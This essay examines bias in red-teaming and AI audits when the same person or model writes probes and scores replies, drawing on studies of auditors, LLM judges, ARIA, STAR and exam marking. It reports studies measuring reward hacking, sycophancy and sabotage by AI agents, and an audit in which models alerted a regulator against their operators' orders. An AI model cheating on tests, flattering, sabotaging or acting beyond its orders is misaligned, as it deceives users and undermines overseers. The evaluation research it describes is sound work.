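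The effect also depended on how the researchers described the behaviour. Slater and colleagues repeated the experiment with five sets of instructions from an earlier study of reward hacking, and the transcripts made no difference. Perhaps those instructions already contained what the auditors needed to know. The transcripts had no consistent effect on sycophancy or on compliance with harmful requests either. The factor of 24.7 therefore applies to one set of instructions and isn't a general estimate of how much an auditor's reading matters.

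#### Bias or better elicitation?

If the purpose is to find failures, the auditors who read the abstract did a better job. An auditor with a vague idea of reward hacking may set an ordinary programming task that the target can complete honestly. The resulting score of 1.7 is very weak evidence of whether the target would cheat when honest work can't succeed. By this argument, the higher scores are more accurate, and the uninformed auditors distorted the result.

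However, the higher scores are a misleading estimate of how often the target cheats in ordinary work, because few programmers give an agent an impossible task and a test it can exploit.

I think the most useful distinction is between giving the target an opportunity to fail and pressuring it to fail. A test for flattery needs a flawed plan, because praising a good plan isn't flattery, but the user doesn't need to say how proud he is of it. Similarly, an impossible task gives an agent the opportunity to cheat, while a message about an angry boss adds pressure. Slater and colleagues' averages combine the two. Comparing scores only among scenarios that contained an impossible task would show how much of the rise came from opportunity.

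Scoring guides can try to allow for pressure from the prober. Skapars and Manino's judge gave lower scores when the prober had directly told the target to misbehave. This helps with obvious instructions, but the judge has to guess how much to lower the score. If the judge is a copy of the prober, it may also fail to recognise the prober's wording as leading.

The wording of the judge's question can determine whether a study finds an effect. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave auditors real codebases, system prompts and tool definitions. Their measure of how well audits pass for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, with no significant change in the rate of reward hacking. Slater and colleagues then ran those scenarios with the same resources and found lower reward-hacking scores, on a ten-point scale, in three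 of four pairs of auditor and target. When their judges scored the same audits with Kissane and colleagues' yes-or-no question, there was no significant effect. Slater and colleagues think the ten-point scale is more sensitive.

### A model that reviews its own accusations

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model looks for failures and then helps decide which ones are real. They tested three commercial AI scribes, which write a doctor's notes from the audio or transcript of a consultation. The scribes wrote 565 notes on 142 consultations. Claude Opus 5 checked the notes against the transcripts in twelve searches for different kinds of error and flagged 13,678 possible errors. It rated 5,898 of them important enough to review.

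A fresh copy of Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then reviewed each proposed error, with instructions to reject it if they had any defensible reason to. If they disagreed, GPT-5.4 decided. The panel confirmed 618 of the 5,898 proposed errors, about 10%. It confirmed 37 of 115 wrong doses or measurements and 97 of 395 fabrications, but only 78 of 1,284 omissions. A reviewer can check a dose against the transcript but has to judge whether an omitted fact belonged in the note.

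The scribes wrote their notes without Opus 5's help, so it could not have steered them. The study therefore tests only whether a model favors its own proposed errors when it reviews them, and Opus 5 did not. In a sample of 1,295 proposed errors, Opus 5 confirmed 9.3% of the ones it had proposed, while GPT-5.5 confirmed 17.8% of them. But Opus 5 may be a harsher reviewer in general, and ruling that out would require both models to also review errors proposed by GPT-5.5.

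The instruction mattered far more than the choice of reviewer. Fox and colleagues gave Opus 5 the same 1,295 proposed errors and asked it to keep any that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note went on file. It now confirmed 79.0% of them instead of 9.3%. For text under the wrong heading, the panel had confirmed 4.3% of the proposed errors, while Opus 5 confirmed 88.5%. Under the lenient instruction, 96.5% of the sampled notes were judged to contain an error, compared with 27.8% under the panel's standard.

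The panel confirmed only one in ten of the errors that Opus 5 proposed, but some of those it rejected were clearly real. A doctor on the research team, who did not know the panel's decisions, reviewed nine proposed errors that the panel had rated important but rejected, and considered all nine genuine. An independent clinician said the same of four others. The two also upheld 32 of the 33 confirmed errors they saw between them, so they may have tended to agree with any error they were shown. Even so, a low confirmation rate can come from a strict second scorer as easily as from a careless first one, and the same applies to the human red teamers whose claims failed a check.

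The models also didn't show much favor toward models from their own developer. GPT-5.4 decided 812 disagreements between Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, and it sided with Opus 5 in 531 of them. This is probably mostly because GPT-5.4 was instructed to reject doubtful errors, and Opus 5 was usually the one rejecting them.

### Favouring one's own answers

Many studies have found that models prefer their own writing, but this may not be good evidence about models that both write the probes and score the replies. Khullar and colleagues summarise several of these studies. Panickssery and colleagues showed in 2024 that GPT-4 can recognise its own answers, and linked this ability to its preference for them. Wataoka and colleagues traced the preference to familiarity, because models give higher ratings to text that is more predictable to them, as their own text is. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that models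 also favour other models from the same family. Some of this preference may be deserved, because a model that writes better answers will often be right to choose them. But Chen and colleagues used questions with checkable answers and found that the preference does most harm when the model is wrong.

In all these studies, the judge rates something that it, or a model like it, has written. In a combined role, the judge writes the question and rates the target's reply. A preference for one's own answers depends on which model is the target, while the own-probe difference depends on who wrote the probe. A study could therefore find a strong preference for one's own answers without providing any evidence about D.

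The two biases could push the failure rate in opposite directions. Suppose Gemma tests another copy of Gemma for flattery. A bias towards familiar answers may lead it to pass flattering replies and record too few failures, while a bias towards counting its own probes as successful may lead it to record too many. When one model writes the probes, answers them and scores the replies, the measured rate could be accurate only because the two errors happened to cancel.

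A judge's leniency toward a related model may have affected the comparisons between targets in *BLOOM-WILT*. One of the four targets was Gemma-4-E4B, a smaller relative of the Gemma model that wrote the probes and judged the replies. It looked much safer than the others on several behaviours. On self-harm, for example, it scored 32 with WILT, while the other three scored almost 100. Sonnet re-scored only conversations with Qwen, so its scores can't rule out that the Gemma judge was lenient toward Gemma-4-E4B.

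Most of the gap is probably real, however, because Gemma-4-E4B seems to be harder to steer than the other targets. As a check, the study included a harmless behaviour, bringing up goblins in unrelated conversations. Gemma-4-E4B scored 12 on this and the others scored at least 85. Even a lenient judge would find it hard to overlook a mention of goblins. The Gemma judge also gave Gemma-4-E4B 99 for reinforcing delusions, so it can't have been lenient about everything.

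### Separate judges make mistakes too

Using a different model as the judge prevents a model from favouring its own probes, but the new judge may still score inaccurately. Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 Bloom transcripts, the best of 11 judges. Sonnet 4.5 came second with 0.75. Gupta and colleagues note that these two probably did well partly because the team had refined the judge's instructions in response to mistakes the two models made. Replacing Opus 4.1 with a less accurate judge for the sake of independence could make the scores less reliable.

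Scoring models can also differ in what they count as harmful. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none and 18 left the definition to the scoring model. They also compared eight automated scorers, which produced attack success rates from 1.9% to 7.7% for the same responses. The scorers' agreement with a human annotator ranged from a kappa of 0.21 to 0.81.

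Which of two models looked safer depended on the scorer. The human annotator found that attacks succeeded on 4.2% of responses from Llama 2 and 5.0% from Llama 3, practically no difference. The rates were 4.4% and 1.9% according to the HarmBench classifier, a model trained to recognise successful attacks, and 3.5% and 7.7% according to OpenAI's moderation tool.

HarmBench and the moderation tool both made identifiable mistakes. HarmBench missed 14 of Llama 3's responses to requests for misinformation, such as fake news and fake reviews. The moderation tool, which reads the response without the prompt, flagged 34 harmless responses from Llama 3, 32 of them apparently refusals. Many of these mentioned the bomb or weapon that the model was refusing to help with. The errors affected one model more than the other, so the difference between their scores was also wrong. Meridian Labs sensibly advises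 Petri users to trust differences between runs more than absolute scores, but that would not have avoided the error here.

Tools that scan models for security weaknesses have the same problem. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) examined Garak, a popular scanner that sends prepared attacks to a model and counts the successes. Most of its built-in scorers use fixed rules, such as searching for refusal phrases. Erez and colleagues ran 25 kinds of attack on three models and had both Garak's scorers and Grok 4.1 score the responses. Grok and Garak's scorers disagreed on more than 5% of responses for 22 kinds of attack, and on more than half for six. For the "Misleading" attack, they disagreed on 97% of responses, so the result depended almost entirely on the choice of scorer.

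Erez and colleagues then used GPT-5.2 to check the scores and chose the scorers that agreed with it more often. This raised accuracy from 72% to 89%. Human labels on some of the responses supported using GPT-5.2 as a reference. But accuracy here mostly means agreement with GPT-5.2, so any mistakes that Grok and GPT-5.2 share would make the scanner look more accurate than it is.

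## Ways of separating the roles, compared

Organisers can reduce bias by replacing the judge, fixing the scoring rules in advance, controlling what the scorers know, or taking some choices away from the prober. Two large red-teaming exercises and a school exam reform show how some of these measures work in practice.

### Testers and assessors in NIST's pilot

If Joan had written down what counts as flattery before testing the chatbot, she couldn't have changed her standard after reading the bakery reply. But she would still have written the leading prompt and judged whether the reply met the standard.

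NIST's ARIA pilot combined fixed rules with a separate group of scorers. *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) sets out the design. The report on the pilot, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes seven applications submitted by five organisations. The applications did harmless tasks that stood in for riskier ones. Some had to discuss television series without giving away the plot, as a substitute for protecting private or dangerous information. Others planned meals around dietary restrictions or gave travel advice. A "test packet" for each task listed what an application could and couldn't tell the user. Red teamers, who didn't know which application they were using, tried to make it break these rules. Trained assessors then decided whether the attacks had succeeded.

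The rules still left a lot to judgment. In 741 assessments across scripted tests, ordinary use and red teaming, annotators considered whether an application had broken a rule. They answered "unable to determine" in 111 of them, or 15%. Some of these cases may have come from good red teaming, because NIST's *ARIA Red Teamer Orientation* encouraged people to try ambiguous requests. A prober who scored their own attacks by the same rules would have the most room for self-confirmation in these cases.

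The red teamers also reported how many of their attacks had succeeded. NIST converted both groups' answers to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher scores mean more risk. For three example applications, the red teamers' reports gave scores of 2.0, 3.1 and 1.9, while the annotators' answers about broken rules gave 3.9, 5.4 and 4.2.

The two groups probably counted different things, since it would be surprising if people trying to break the applications underestimated their own success by this much. If a red teamer tries five attacks in one conversation and one works, the red teamer reports 20% success, but an annotator can mark the whole conversation as a violation. The numbers are therefore weak evidence about bias in either direction. They would have been much more useful if both groups had judged each attack separately.

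### Two annotators and an arbitrator

In Google DeepMind's STAR exercise, at least two outside scorers rated every conversation. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes 8,360 conversations in which people tried to make a chatbot break a safety rule. A program generated each red teamer's instructions by randomly combining a rule to break, a level of aggression and a type of use to imitate, such as looking for information. For rules about hate speech and stereotypes, it also chose a group to target. The red teamers chose the topic and wrote the messages, so they could still steer the conversation, but they couldn't all concentrate on whichever rule was easiest to break.

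Two annotators then rated whether the chatbot had broken the rule (definitely, probably, probably not or definitely not) and explained their ratings. This resembles ACTFL's double rating of language interviews, except that neither annotator had conducted the conversation. If their ratings were two or more steps apart, an arbitrator read the conversation and both explanations and gave a third rating. The researchers kept all three ratings.

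The arbitrator doesn't see every disagreement that matters. If one annotator chooses "probably broke the rule" and the other chooses "probably didn't", they disagree about the verdict, but their ratings are only one step apart, so the arbitrator doesn't see the conversation. The arbitrator also doesn't see conversations where both annotators make the same mistake. An organiser who mainly wants a failure rate should send every split verdict to arbitration, however small the gap.

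Weidinger and colleagues found that arbitrators usually weighed both explanations instead of siding with one annotator. Weighing both helps when people disagree about what a rule means, such as whether a story that contains a stereotype also promotes it. But a persuasive explanation could anchor the arbitrator. Asking arbitrators for a provisional rating before showing them the explanations would reveal how often this happens.

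Agreement between annotators was 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect, similar to the 0.55 for the reviewers of the attacks on Anthropic's models, though the two studies used different measures. Annotators disagreed partly over who was to blame when a red teamer had tricked or forced the chatbot into a harmful answer. Some blamed the red teamer, even though the form's instructions were to judge only the chatbot. A single score can't show whether an annotator thought the reply was harmless or blamed the red teamer for it.

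Annotators who belonged to the targeted group said the chatbot had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with about 40% for other annotators. Whether the red teamer belonged to the group made no significant difference to how often attacks succeeded. The gap between annotators is another reason to choose outside scorers with relevant experience.

STAR may also contain the data for a good estimate of the own-probe difference. Of the 313 participants, 225 did some red teaming and 286 did some annotation, so at least 198 did both. They never annotated their own conversations, but as soon as each conversation ended, the red teamer recorded whether the chatbot had broken the rule. Weidinger and colleagues don't compare these judgments with the annotators' ratings. A comparison would have to allow for differences between the two forms and for the deliberate matching of annotators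 to topics.

### Second markers with the same sympathies

New York's Regents examinations, which high school students take to graduate, show how a second scorer can fail. The state sets the questions, so the teachers who score the answers can't influence what is asked. But until 2012, teachers at the students' own schools marked the papers.

Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, looked for unusual jumps in the number of students scoring at the cutoffs of 55 and 65 points out of 100. They estimate that between 2004 and 2010, teachers inflated more than 40% of the core-subject scores that would have fallen just below a cutoff. The inflated scores made up about 6% of all the tests.

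The exams already had safeguards much like STAR's. Two teachers marked each essay independently, and a third marked it if the first two scores weren't equal or adjacent. In mathematics and science, different teachers had to mark the written answers again if a paper scored between 60 and 64. But all these teachers worked at the same school and probably wanted its students to graduate. Dee and colleagues found that performance pay and school ratings could not explain the score inflation, and they think many teachers wanted to help their students.

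The rule about marking papers again would have raised the pass rate even if every teacher had been honest. Suppose a second marking is equally likely to move a score up or down by two points. A paper with 64 points might rise to 66 and pass, but nobody marks a 66 again to see whether it should be a 64. The checks on red teamers' claims had the opposite problem, because they could only lower the failure rate. Giving the second scorer a random sample of all the transcripts avoids both problems.

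In 2011 the state told schools to stop re-marking exams that scored just below the cutoffs, and the manipulation fell by about 80%. In 2012 it had teachers from other schools mark the exams at central locations, and the manipulation disappeared. This is unusually strong evidence that changing the scoring arrangements can remove a bias. But central marking came second, when only about a fifth of the manipulation remained, so nobody knows how well it would have worked alone. The reform dealt with teachers' sympathies and did not address the effects of having asked the questions.

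Red teaming has the same weakness when the second scorer is a colleague who also wants the project to succeed.

### What the scorer knows, and when

An organiser can hide the prober's prediction, the prober's score and the target's identity from the second scorer. Hiding them doesn't remove steering, as the interrogation experiment showed, and the scorer may still need some of the prober's knowledge, such as the fact that the bakery plan leaves out wages.

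Forensic scientists have a similar problem, since an analyst who already knows a suspect's DNA profile may read an unclear crime scene sample as a match. In *Context Management Toolbox* (2015), Dror, Thompson and colleagues propose linear sequential unmasking, following a 2008 proposal for DNA work. The analyst receives information in a planned order and might, for example, interpret the crime scene sample before seeing the suspect's profile. A later version also involves judging how objective, relevant and biasing each piece of information is. *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025), from CSAFE, an American centre for forensic statistics, presents a worksheet that helps laboratories apply this version.

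A red-teaming exercise could use the same idea. The second scorer reads the transcript and records a score, then reads the prober's factual note about the missing wages and changes the score if necessary. The scorer sees the prober's own score and reasons last, and the organiser keeps every version. If most scores change after the factual note, the prober's knowledge mattered. If they change only after the scorer sees the prober's score, anchoring is a more likely cause, although the prober's reasons might also have been good.

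Experiments have shown that biasing information and the order in which examiners receive information can affect forensic decisions. They don't show how much this procedure would improve red-teaming scores, but it takes so little effort that it is worth trying anyway.

### Taking choices away from the prober

When someone else writes the probes, the person conducting the test has much less opportunity to steer it. ARIA did this in one part of the pilot, where a program sent each application a fixed list of questions. The meal planner, for example, had to suggest hamburgers and hot dogs for a vegetarian, someone with a nut allergy and someone with coeliac disease.

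On the annotators' question about broken rules, the three example applications scored 3.0, 5.0 and 5.3 in the scripted tests and 3.9, 5.4 and 4.2 in live red teaming. The first two therefore looked riskier in live red teaming, but the third, the meal planner, looked riskier in the scripted tests. Each script had only three to eight questions, so a few well-chosen or badly chosen ones could easily account for these differences. Whoever writes the script can also steer the results as much as any red teamer, and scripted tests don't allow follow-up questions when an answer is evasive.

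A known-clean control works differently. The organiser secretly includes a target that doesn't have the failure in question, and anything the prober records against it is a false alarm. Suppose Joan records flattery in 24% of her conversations with the real chatbot and in 15% of her conversations with the control. If she also catches 90% of real flattery, the correction for false alarms gives

(0.24 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15) = 0.12

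so the chatbot really flatters in about 12% of her conversations. The control supplies the false-alarm rate for Joan's own transcripts, which the correction needs.

A convincing control is hard to build. If Joan recognises it, she may score it more carefully than the real chatbot. Its replies also need to be about as ambiguous as the real chatbot's acceptable ones, or it will produce too few false alarms. A chatbot that stays honest in ordinary conversations may also flatter under pressure, which would make it unsuitable as a clean control. ARIA hid the applications' identities, but all of them came from participating organisations, so none was known to be free of failures. Scripted exam candidates are closer to such a control, because the researchers know in advance how well they will perform.

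### Scoring the prober's conduct

An organiser who can't prevent steering can still measure it. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, a study of how to make Petri's audits look more like real use. They gave two judge models the full transcripts but told them to score only what the auditor had written, including the system messages and simulated tool results. The judges had to support every score with evidence from that text.

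They rated eight qualities from 1 to 10. Three describe pressure: how obvious the harmful intent was, how hard the auditor pushed the target to act, and how hard the target's system message did. A fourth measures how many opportunities the target had to do something consequential. The other four cover how detailed the scenario was, how slowly the auditor reached the main test, how persistently it adapted, and whether it tested the intended behaviour. An audit can get full marks for this last quality even if the target refuses to do anything wrong.

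Such scores can reveal steering. Suppose Joan and Omar each test the same chatbot 100 times, and a judge classifies 80 of Joan's conversations and 20 of Omar's as leading. The chatbot flatters in 60% of leading conversations and 30% of plain ones, whoever conducts them. Joan therefore finds flattery in 54% of her conversations and Omar in 36% of his. From those totals alone, Joan might seem quicker to label a reply as flattery, but her rate matches Omar's within each type of conversation.

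Ahlqvist and colleagues used the scores to solve a similar problem. In their method, the auditor drafts several versions of each message, and a copy of the target model criticises them and picks the most realistic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 showed more concerning behaviour with this method than in ordinary audits, while GPT-5.5 showed less. Each target had influenced its own audits, so GPT-5.5 might have received an easier test. But the judges found that the audits had changed in much the same way for all three targets, becoming longer, more detailed and more gradual, with less pressure and less obvious harmful intent. The researchers concluded that the targets had responded differently to similar changes.

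Audits that are similar on average can still give two models different tests, as happened in one scenario. The target monitored pollution at a power station where the managers had neglected repairs. In the ordinary audit, GPT-5.5 learned that the company was about to submit false figures, and it alerted the regulator against orders. In the realistic version, the plant manager was available and nobody had exceeded a legal limit, and GPT-5.5 used the approved channel. Sonnet 4.6's realistic version reached a crisis in which every manager was unavailable, and Sonnet contacted the regulator.

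The method has other weaknesses. The judges can see the target's replies, and a shocking reply may make the message before it look more manipulative. The organiser could hide the replies when judges score the system message and the opening message, but later messages often make no sense without them. Probers may also press harder in response to refusals, so the safest target may face the most pressure. Comparing only the opening messages would avoid both problems but would ignore everything the prober did later. One of the judges refused to rate 126 of the 893 transcripts, mostly ones about weapons or hacking, and the researchers didn't check the judges' ratings against human ones.

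Measuring pressure still seems worthwhile because its effects can be large. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite a study by Lindner and two colleagues of Google's Gemini agents, in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to almost zero.

### The designs side by side

The designs in this table can be combined, and most exercises would benefit from more than one.

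| Design | What it addresses | What it leaves | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-scoring with a rubric fixed in advance | Standards that change after the prober sees the replies | Anchoring, steering, and self-confirmation in unclear cases | Very low | Indirect: ARIA's trained annotators couldn't decide 15% of cases |
| Second scorer | Missed details and some self-confirmation | Shared sympathies and steering | One more reading | Mixed: extra marking within schools didn't protect the Regents exams |
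| Blind scorer | Anchoring on the prober's score and favouritism towards a target | Steering, and expectations that the probes reveal | One more reading, plus concealment | Fairly good for scoring bias, but the interrogation listeners still absorbed steering |
| Probers who rotate and score each other's work | Makes the own-probe difference measurable | Shared expectations and steering | One more reading, but no extra staff | Sound arithmetic, and STAR shows that large groups can do both jobs |
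| Two scorers and an arbitrator | Careless errors and large disagreements | Shared mistakes and steering | Two readings, sometimes three | STAR used it successfully but didn't compare it with a simpler design |
| Probes written by a third party | The prober's own steering | The writer's steering, and failures that need a follow-up | Writing time and fewer discoveries | ARIA's scripts looked riskier than live probing for one application and safer for two |
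| Probers who don't know which target is a clean control | Measures false alarms | Missed failures and steering | Extra conversations and a convincing control | No direct test in red teaming |
| Separate scores for the prober's conduct | Reveals steering | Doesn't remove it | One more reading | Ahlqvist and colleagues found clear shifts, but without human checks |

### How to spend 600 ratings

Suppose an organiser has ten testers and can collect 600 ratings of flattery on a scale from 0 to 4. The ratings could cover 600 transcripts each scored only by its prober, 300 each scored by its prober and one other tester, or 200 each scored by its prober and two others.

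Let the true scores vary from transcript to transcript with a variance of 1, and let each rating contain random error with a variance of 0.5. The gap between two people's ratings of one transcript then has a standard deviation of 1, as in the earlier swap between Joan and Omar. If the organiser reports an average of n transcripts with k ratings each, its standard error is

√[(1 + 0.5/k) / n]

For the second and third options, the organiser reports only the ratings from people who didn't write the probes and uses the probers' ratings to estimate the own-probe difference.

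| Use of the 600 ratings | Standard error of the reported average | Standard error of the own-probe difference |
|---|---|---|
| 600 transcripts, prober only | 0.050 | Can't estimate it |
| 300 transcripts, prober and one other | 0.071 | 0.058 |
| 200 transcripts, prober and two others | 0.079 | 0.061 |

The first option has the smallest standard error, but if testers add 0.2 points to responses to their own probes, its average is too high by four times that standard error. Its typical error from bias and chance combined is then about 0.21, nearly three times that of the second option. The first option is better only if the own-probe difference is smaller than about 0.05, which the organiser cannot check under that option.

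The second option is slightly better than the third for both purposes, but the third option's extra scorer is useful if the organiser needs a reliable verdict on each transcript or wants to know whether two outsiders agree with each other more than they agree with the prober.

But the second option can estimate the own-probe difference only if the testers rotate. Suppose a professional scorer, Priya, gives all 300 second ratings, and she is 0.3 points stricter than the average tester. If the own-probe difference is 0.2 points, the testers' ratings will average 0.5 points higher than hers. Even 3,000 transcripts wouldn't be enough to separate her strictness from the own-probe difference, because no one scores both their own probes and someone else's.

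With rotation, each tester writes the probes for 30 transcripts and scores 30 of their colleagues' transcripts. Joan's tendency to score all transcripts generously raises 30 of the probers' ratings and 30 of the second ratings, so it cancels out. Her transcripts should go to several colleagues, three or four to each, so that one unusual pairing can't have much effect. Testers should also work on the same range of topics. In the third option, each tester writes the probes for 20 transcripts and gives second or third ratings to 40.

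These calculations assume the own-probe difference is the same for every tester. If it varies between testers with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error for ten testers rises from 0.058 to about 0.11, and an average difference of 0.2 becomes hard to detect. Adding testers would reduce the standard error much more than adding transcripts from the same ten.

The first option also takes more time than its number of ratings suggests, because every new transcript needs a conversation. STAR's participants spent 1,614 hours on red teaming and 1,622 on annotation, or about 12 minutes per conversation and at most 6 minutes per rating. At those speeds, the first option's 600 conversations take 116 hours. The second option takes 87 hours, with 58 for its 300 conversations and 29 for the outside ratings. The probers' own ratings should add only a little time to both options, because the probers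 have just read the replies.

### Keeping the prober's score

Organisers still have good reasons to ask probers for scores. A prober has to judge each reply anyway to decide what to write next, and may know things that outsiders don't. And if a chatbot gives out working instructions for a weapon, the developer should hear about it without waiting for two annotators and an arbitrator.

The prober's score should go in a separate column, along with the prober's reasons and any facts the transcript doesn't show. Combining that score with others can hide a bias. NIST calculated each example application's red-teaming score as the unweighted average of the annotators' score and the red teamers' questionnaire score, so half of any bias in the questionnaire score remains in the result.

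Large disagreements between the prober and the second scorer are worth examining whichever of them is right. If the prober's note explains the disagreement, the scoring rules may need to mention something that outsiders overlook. If it doesn't, and the same prober keeps claiming failures that nobody else can see, their other scores deserve less trust.

### Searching for failures and estimating their frequency

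When the aim is to find failures, probers should have a lot of freedom, as long as somebody competent confirms what they find. A clean control or a full rotation would often be a poor use of money here, because nobody needs an unbiased failure rate.

When Ahlqvist and colleagues allowed the auditor 235 turns instead of 30 and let it start over, the worst behaviour it found was more concerning than in a single ordinary audit. But the auditor's adherence to its instructions, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from at least 0.85 in the first attempt to about 0.5 or less from the fourth attempt onwards. The later attempts may have uncovered real problems, but they were a poor basis for estimating how often the target fails the original test.

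An exercise that keeps the best of many attempts also needs separate ratings for choosing and for reporting. In the same study, the researchers asked the target model whether each of several audit attempts looked more genuine than transcripts of real use, then picked the most realistic attempt. For Sonnet 4.6, the chosen attempts won 26% of the comparisons used to select them, but only 18% of new ones. Ordinary audits won 9%, so some of the improvement was real. For Opus 4.8, the chosen attempts won 4.6% of the comparisons used to select them and 1.6% of new ones. Ordinary audits won 2.0%, so the whole apparent improvement was due to chance.

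When the aim is to estimate how often a behavior occurs, a third party should choose a fixed set of realistic prompts, and blind scorers should rate the replies. Probers who also score should rotate. If the conversations have to be live, scorers should also rate the probers' conduct.

An organiser who wants both a search and an estimate can run the search first and use what it finds to write the scoring rules. Someone who took no part in the search can then draw a new set of prompts for the estimate. This set should exclude the prompts that succeeded in the search, because the probers kept those prompts for having worked.
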